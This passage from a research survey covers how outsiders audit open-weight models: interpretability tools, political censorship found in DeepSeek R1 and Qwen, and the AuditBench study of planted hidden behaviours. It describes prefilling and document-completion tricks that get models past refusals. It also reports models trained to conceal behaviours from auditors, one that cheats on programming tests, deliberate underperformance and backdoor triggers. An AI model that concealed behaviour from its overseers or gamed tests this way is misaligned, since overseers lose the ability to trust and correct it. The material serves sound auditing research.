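An outside organisation therefore depends on someone having built the tools for its particular model. Each SAE fits the activations at one point in one model, so a company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo cannot use the Gemma SAEs. It could train a few of its own, as Goodfire did for Llama, but Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many weights as the largest Gemma 3 model. A company that has fine-tuned Gemma 3 could probably adapt the existing SAEs by briefly training them further on its own data. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat models this way, starting from the SAEs for the pretrained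 models and using chat data.

Some methods need far fewer resources. Probes, for example, need only labelled prompts. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates the activations at a middle layer into a list of words related to what the model is working on. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that applies a single linear calculation per layer. They have released the code and some ready-made lenses, and an online demonstration runs on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B.

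McDougall and colleagues, who built Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind, say in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they have "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though they hope the release will be useful to others. They are more interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour than in inventing new kinds of SAE.

Smith and colleagues had expected SAE features to beat ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A single feature did much worse, failing even on the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field, although SAEs helped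 them find the formatting differences in their data.

### How much the features leave out

An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of every activation. Researchers measure the effect of this loss by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. That average can hide the loss of important information. When Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. The SAE had apparently discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

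An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in those data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than these data.

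The list of features also changes with the size of the dictionary. A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which can also contain features that the smaller one missed. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters, as an open problem. An auditor who finds no "favoured supplier" feature in a dictionary of 16,000 features might still find one in a dictionary of 262,000.

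A convincing description is weak evidence too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also applied the usual tests to SAEs in which either the directions or the pattern of active features was fixed at random values.

| Test | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can interpret the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
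| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row shows that even a causal test needs a baseline. Someone who tested only the trained SAE might have taken its score of 0.72 as proof that its features were real, but the random version did just as well.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Probes, SAEs and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of a network whose weights are still random. The paper's title refers to a brain-imaging study in which the standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against clearly stated alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

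An organisation with the weights can apply this advice by running the same analysis on random directions, or on a copy of the model with random weights. It should discard any explanation that looks equally good in that test. These results do not make SAEs useless, and Smith and colleagues think the features have far more structure than chance would produce. But an auditor cannot use the usual scores to determine which features to trust.

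### Reading individual neurons

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if researchers could understand a model's neurons directly. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP block. For each token, it computes one number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the residual stream. Neurons are already part of every open-weight model, so nobody has to train a dictionary to find them.

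Researchers moved away from using individual neurons as the unit of analysis because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons must use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

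In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on the early neuron studies at OpenAI, said that the field, himself included, had misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions grow out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

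Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, examined each neuron in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in two halves, its positive activations and its negative ones. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started counted only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, by its most generous measure. He calls the new audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on which activations he ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job.

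In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. They traced circuits of about 100 neurons and changed the model's output by steering those neurons, without training any extra network.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up to Cammarata's essay, tested the claim more directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's expert blocks to zero, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, and gave the descriptions to another model:

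- It could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Its predictions of how strongly the neuron would respond to each token, put in place of the real activations, repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off (as a share of the damage that could be repaired, and only where the neuron was strongly active).
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

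The second result is the most persuasive, because a description that merely sounded good would not repair the model. That result still leaves 27% of the repairable damage unexplained, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also supports the basic claim. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer. The two prompts have little in common, so the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things if one studies only its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. An earlier automatic description of when the neuron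 is active did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. An auditor can therefore read how a model recalls a fact, but should expect to find it spread across many neurons.

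*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find planted behaviour. A company with labelled examples is probably still better off training a probe, and one that has no examples or does not know what it is looking for should probably use neurons.

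### Why critics are unconvinced

The strongest evidence for sparse neurons came from one model, and a larger comparison makes it look less encouraging. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured what share of its neurons each had to keep per token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

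Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose a single token could run to 286,000 lines. Inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure left out a block of neurons that its test model uses for every token. With that block included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These neuron counts do not test Cammarata's estimate that 90% of the halves have one main job.

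Other critics doubt that understanding individual neurons would be enough to understand the whole model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. There is no agreed way to measure this, so his figure is better read as a sign of how far he thinks the field has to go.

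### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

No current method explains a model fully enough for someone to predict how it will behave on new kinds of input. A probe detects one property, and SAEs and transcoders describe an imperfect copy of the calculation. Ablation tests a cause only on the prompts that someone chose. The 95% accuracy in Goodfire's test is for predicting whether one neuron will be active in a passage. An answer depends on thousands of neurons at every token and on the model's attention components, which neuron descriptions do not cover.

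The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original aims of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron may have a clear description on ordinary text but do something else on text that no researcher has tried. Goodfire's agents went beyond ordinary text by writing passages that activated neurons unusually strongly, but they were looking for more of what each description already covered.

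Two of the leading research teams have scaled back their ambitions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

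These methods can still help the company with the purchasing assistant if it already suspects a bias. It can train a probe for the favoured supplier, look for neurons that help produce the supplier's name, and ablate them to see whether the recommendations change. But if the bias appears only with a certain reference code, the relevant neurons may stay inactive on every prompt the company tries, and their descriptions would probably not mention the code.

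## Finding political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Outside researchers have found behaviour in open-weight models that the developers had not documented. The best-studied case is political censorship in models from Chinese companies. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with the weights but not the training data. Users soon noticed that R1 would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

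### Supplying the first words of R1's reasoning

R1 writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers. Its typical reply to a question about Tiananmen was that it was not sure how to approach the topic, followed by an offer to talk about mathematics, coding and logic instead. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, checked whether the information was missing from R1 or present but left out of its answers.

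Researchers used a technique called prefilling, inserting the words "I know this." after the marker that opens R1's reasoning and then letting the model continue. A model builds on supplied words as it does on its own, and a refusal is unlikely to follow "I know this." R1 then described the students and workers in Tiananmen Square, their demands for free speech and democratic government, the declaration of martial law, and casualties estimated in the thousands.

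Rager and Bau then gave R1 a longer opening, which said that R1's fine-tuning had taught it to avoid certain points and ended with the number 1 to start a list. R1 completed the list with the Tiananmen protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, Uighur separatists, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. The same opening in Chinese produced a broader list, covering any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

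The researchers warned that they did not yet fully understand the causal connection between these lists and R1's behaviour. In the opening they supplied, they had stated that a list of forbidden points existed, and a model may well complete such a list even if its training never included one. The user's question had also mentioned the first item. The lists are useful for choosing topics to test, but only testing can show whether the model avoids those topics.

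### An automatic search for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that generates such lists and tests every item. It starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and repeats three steps:

1. It supplies the opening of a list of forbidden topics and keeps the first ten items the model adds.
2. It discards items that repeat earlier ones.
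3. It has the model write six requests about each new item and then respond to them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the item counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round.

The researchers first tried the program on Tulu 3 8B. Its developers had published its safety training data, so the researchers knew which 36 topics the model was supposed to refuse. The program found 83% of them. Asking the model what it refused found 77% and took fewer prompts.

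DeepSeek made a 70-billion-weight version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. Direct questions did not reveal this model's politically sensitive topics, but the program found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and several others.

Nearly all refusals (96% in a sample of 300 responses) came after R1 wrote no reasoning. But when the researchers forced R1 to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not explain most of the refusals.

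The program can find only topics that the model can put into words, as Rager and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot show whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model picked it up by accident. Finding that out would require access to the training data.

### R1 1776 and the return of refusals

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove the censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts in several languages. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes a test on more than 1,000 examples and says that the model matched the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

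Rager and colleagues ran their program on two copies of the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, one at 8-bit precision and one at 16-bit. The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none. When asked about Tiananmen, the 8-bit copy refused without reasoning first, and the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the 16-bit version during development but was serving the 8-bit version to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

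Quantisation brought refusals back in this case, but the evidence comes from one model, and the paper does not give the two copies' overall refusal rates or establish the cause. Perplexity's training may have changed many weights only slightly, and the rounding may then have erased some of those changes.

Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers when they sent 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service. This does not contradict the earlier result, since they probably used the full-size model and may have run their test after the fix.

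An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues used prefilling to get answers from the original R1, then used two OpenAI models to compare their accuracy with that of R1 1776's answers on 600 prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The difference is modest and relies on other models' ratings, but it suggests that Perplexity's training may have made the model less accurate on these topics.

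### Slanted answers that refusal counts miss

Counting only refusals badly underestimates R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models treated as safe. R1 gave a stock pro-government answer to 97.3% of them and openly refused only 2.7%. For example, its answer to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement was that Taiwan had always been part of China.

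R1's censorship also varied with the task and the language. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. When they translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but 61% in Farsi.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that slanted answers were far more common than refusals across nine open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 refused none of the test questions on Chinese politics, but its answers received the highest possible score for slant, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have found no censorship.

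A model's country of origin is not a reliable guide either. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.AI, made both GLM-Z1, which had a slant score of 3.75, and GLM-4, which scored 1.08. Answers to comparable questions about Western politics scored about 1.0. An organisation therefore has to test the particular model it plans to use. These studies all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so none of them tested it.

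Even results for the same model can conflict. Naseh and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of R1 censored only 0.15% of their prompts, but Rager and colleagues had found that it refused to discuss many political topics. The two teams used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

### Drawing honest answers from Qwen3

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of getting censored models to answer truthfully. It mainly uses two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, both small enough to run on a single processor.

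The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet, Falun Gong and Covid. From these they chose the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, favouring questions it answered falsely over those it refused to answer. They used 10 to tune their techniques and kept 90 for the test. To get the true answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's responses and had another model check them.

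Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked whether it contradicted any of the facts. The researchers tried these techniques:

- **System prompt:** tell the model to be honest or to act as a neutral encyclopedia.
- **Examples:** put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question.
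- **Answer prefill:** supply the first words of the model's answer.
- **User prefill:** supply the start of a user's message and let the model continue it.
- **Document completion:** drop the chat format and have the model continue a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" refuses the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it.
- **Refusal removal:** remove from the weights a direction associated with refusals.
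- **Steering:** add a direction associated with truthfulness to the activations.
- **Honesty fine-tuning:** train the model further on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

The table gives the average honesty score, followed by the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Technique | Needs the weights? | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.8; 36.6% | 17.2; 45.4% |
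| System prompt | No | 52.3; 35.2% | 19.8; 36.2% |
| Examples | No | 66.1; 20.7% | 25.8; 48.4% |
| Answer prefill | No, but needs control of the prompt format | 53.4; 29.0% | 23.1; 48.3% |
| User prefill | No, but needs control of the prompt format | 37.9; 40.6% | 15.5; 14.9% |
| Document completion | No, but needs control of the prompt format | 62.9; 16.9% | 34.8; 29.4% |
| Refusal removal | Yes | 55.2; 23.4% | 26.1; 57.8% |
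| Steering | Yes | 59.5; 24.8% | 25.9; 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Yes | 52.0; 32.9% | 40.2; 37.0% |

For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.0, and 3.9% of its answers contradicted a fact. Since the facts themselves came from GPT-4.1-mini, a rate of zero is probably unattainable on this test. But both Qwen models stayed well above 3.9% with every technique, so no technique removed all the false answers. The smaller model's rate of 14.9% with user prefill looks good only because its answers mentioned just 8.6% of the facts.

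Honesty fine-tuning worked best on the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts the model got right rose from 26% to 73%. The training data was unrelated to the censored topics, so the model must already have learned these facts.

Some techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Putting ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness before the question made answers noticeably more truthful, and fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset also helped.

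The researchers then tried examples and document completion on three much larger models. With document completion, the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1-0528 rose from 15.3 to 82.6, and the share of answers that contradicted a fact fell from 37.6% to 5.6%. For Qwen3.5-397B, the score rose from 27.1 to 75.6 and the share fell from 43.8% to 13.8%. Examples raised the score of MiniMax-M2.5 from 26.9 to 74.6. The larger models gained more than the small ones, so an auditor should not assume that censorship is harder to get around in a more capable model.

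### Detecting false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting false answers without changing how the model responds. The simplest was to show the model one of its own answers, present it as another model's work and ask whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on false and truthful answers, was 86.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

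| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges its answer as if another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model says whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuned model judges the original model's answer | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The wording of the question made a big difference. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it did worse than guessing, answering yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

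The probe learned from 306 pairs of examples about unrelated subjects. On Qwen3-32B it wrongly flagged 43% of truthful answers, so an auditor would have to check many good answers by hand.

All these figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because the researchers excluded answers whose honesty score and fact counts disagreed. An auditor working with real answers would have to assess the ambiguous ones too.

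### What required the weights

Most of these results required only prompting. Examples, system prompts and asking the model to judge its own answers would work through any ordinary chat service. Prefilling and document completion need a service that lets the user control the exact text the model continues. According to Rager and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude service allowed prefilling in 2025, but most popular services, including those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok, did not. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use prefilling on it.

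Running the downloaded model also shows how it behaves without any filters a hosted service adds. When Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts. Alibaba's web chatbot censored the same model much more strictly.

Methods that do need the weights sometimes gave better results, as honesty fine-tuning did on the smaller Qwen model. They can also show what inside the model influences its behaviour. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B together, with some features reserved for each model. One of Qwen's features controlled censorship. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen, and pushing it the other way produced a more truthful answer. The same changes had almost no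 effect on Llama.

This is better evidence about causes than R1's list of forbidden topics, but Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find such a feature because of the work by Rager and colleagues. Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's method flagged as exclusive to one model were not meaningful, and they do not claim to know whether this feature came from deliberate training or from the data. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder and found no evidence that it helped bring out hidden facts.

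In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), probes detected political sensitivity with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy in four models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of the answers that people reviewed, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. An auditor who relied on the probes would have thought the two models much more alike than they were.

### Why this case favours auditors

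These auditors knew which topics to test because China's censorship is well documented. Naseh and colleagues could draw theirs from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and Casademunt and colleagues began with 12 well-known topics.

They also had the true answers, because historical facts about Tiananmen are available outside China and uncensored models could supply and check them in bulk. Independent facts are especially important for document completion, because a prompt that promises an "unbiased" answer pushes the model to depart from its usual reply. Without those facts, an auditor could not tell whether the new answer was a suppressed truth or made up.

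R1 censored more than 90% of questions in 86 of the 96 categories that Naseh and colleagues tested, so a few direct questions would have exposed the censorship. The Qwen3 models sometimes answered truthfully without any help, which showed that they had the information.

The company with the biased purchasing assistant would have few of these advantages. Nobody has published a list of suppliers that a model might favour, and there may be no single correct recommendation to compare with its answers.

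Auditors sometimes find things they were not looking for. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they had not known about that controlled refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. But they noticed the feature because its automatically generated description looked worth investigating, and a preference for one supplier might not stand out as clearly.

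## Detecting hidden behaviour planted in training

An auditor may have no list of topics to test and no reason to suspect that anything is hidden. To measure how well inspection works in that situation, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and give the model to an auditor without saying what the behaviour is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on 56 models.

### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

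Each AuditBench model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

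The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, then used a system prompt to tell each of these models that it was PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, prompts designed to draw out a confession succeeded about 9% of the time with models trained on conversations and about 51% of the time with those trained on documents. The researchers therefore trained two versions of each model to conceal its behaviour. The milder training had the model imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession. The tougher training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it cut the two rates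 to about 1% and 2%. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models.

### What the investigating agent found

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then named ten behaviours the model might have. An audit succeeded if another model judged any of the ten correct. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

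One set allowed only ordinary chat, including system prompts. The other twelve each added one tool. Three of these tools make a model write something other than a normal reply: prefilling, text completion (having the model continue raw text without the chat format) and user sampling (having the model write the user's next message). The agent could use each by hand or through a helper model that wrote and ran up to 100 varied prompts.

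| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools count as black-box methods, but they need control over the exact text the model continues, as does the prefilling used on R1.

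Five of the tools were white-box methods: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which reads middle-layer activations as if they were the model's final output) and an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activations in words). On one of the easier groups, the models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. But text completion with a helper model reached 86.6% on the same group. On the models with the tougher concealment training, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

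The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group. The autoencoder clearly helped with one model, which argued against AI regulation. The agent identified that behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 when the autoencoder showed it active features about AI governance. The activation oracle (14 of 16) and two of the black-box tools (15 of 16) still did better.

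The overall figure of 58.0% combines groups with very different results. Text completion works well on models that learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because continuing raw text is close to how they learned it. On models trained on conversations and then given the tougher concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An organisation that downloads a model does not know which group the model resembles.

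### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced evidence of the planted behaviour, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

The agent sometimes didn't use a useful tool. For example, it never tried text completion by hand in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Much of the helper model's value probably came from making the agent run many varied prompts at once.

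Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false reports. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Given Petri's summaries, the agent found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but the model that puts animal welfare first in only 37, down from 60.

The agent also misread sound evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder's active features related to the format of programming contests, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent attributed this to sycophancy.

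When the agent followed up a clue properly, it could find well-hidden behaviour. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that praised Anthropic researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. But with user sampling, the model wrote user messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's replies to different kinds of user and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the method used to plant it. The purchasing company could try user sampling on its assistant. If the assistant kept writing user messages that contained a particular reference code, the company would have a reason to test that code.

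### How far the AuditBench results apply

These success rates could underestimate or overestimate how well a real audit would do. Haiku 4.5 was already a modest model when the researchers chose it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. Some planted behaviours may also have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with ordinary Qwen3-14B and found that only 7 clearly showed their documented behaviour. To count, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than Qwen did. The paper's proposed method worked on all seven.

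Other features of the test made the auditing agent's job easier. The agent knew each model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. The behaviours came from short, narrow fine-tuning, and such behaviours tend to leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually over a whole training run. Because every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, the test also cannot measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

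Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier contest in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes another contest, in which a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests and classified one correctly. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reports a contest in which auditors received a clean model and a compromised version of it. With language models, the effective methods all needed some hint about the kind of behaviour involved.

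### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who also has the model from before the fine-tuning can compare the two and look for what changed. This is possible when a third party has altered a public model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1. The purchasing company could do it if it learned which public model its assistant came from. An auditor can also compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with the earlier Kimi K3, but the differences would include everything that Moonshot improved. When a developer publishes only the finished weights, the auditor has no earlier model to compare them with. The comparison also misses any hidden behaviour that was already in the original model.

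Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text and subtract their output scores. For a token *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

Δ(*v*, *x*) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

At each position they list the tokens whose scores increased most, then count how often each token is listed. Suppose the purchasing models are given a sentence about the weather. The original gives the favoured supplier's name a score of −4.0 and the altered copy gives it −2.5. Neither model would print the name there, but the increase of 1.5 may be among the largest at that position. If the same happens in thousands of unrelated sentences, the name rises to the top of the count, even if nobody thought to ask about suppliers.

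On models with planted biases, one pass of this method found words related to about a third of the biases. It also beat an older method that compares activations, even when the fine-tuning data was mixed with twice as much ordinary text. A GPT-5 agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning better from this method's word lists than from the older method's. The method requires the two models to share a tokenizer.

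Comparing models has not solved the harder half of AuditBench, the models trained on conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two comparison methods on the benchmark. One keeps only the strongest pattern in the differences between two models' weights, and the other exaggerates the differences in their output scores until normally improbable words appear. Both did much better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but the weight method stayed close to the baseline on those trained on conversations.

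An auditor without the exact original model can try to build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. The substitute learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its hidden behaviour, which those prompts never trigger. The auditor then runs a wider set of prompts through both and reads the prompts where the two models' activations differ most.

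One suspect model answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method was scored on how near the top it ranked groups of prompts related to the trigger, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.78 for this model, against 0.18 for a random order. For a model whose trigger was a fixed string, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. These results depend on the test prompts coming close to the trigger. A model given no information about the triggers produced most of the 518 groups, but the researchers specified a few related groups themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

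### Why searching for a trigger fails

Many AuditBench behaviours appear once the auditor raises roughly the right subject. A backdoor can have a much narrower trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possibilities. A company testing a million sequences a second would need about 10 billion years to try them all, and it would not know in advance that the trigger had five tokens.

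With image classifiers, defenders can search for a trigger by starting with a random pattern and gradually adjusting its pixels to change the output. This is harder with text, because a token is either present or absent. A trigger may also be a condition, such as the year being 2028, rather than a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of that kind from the model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

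### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model through data poisoning, which means placing documents where they will end up in the training data. This is possible because developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. People used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

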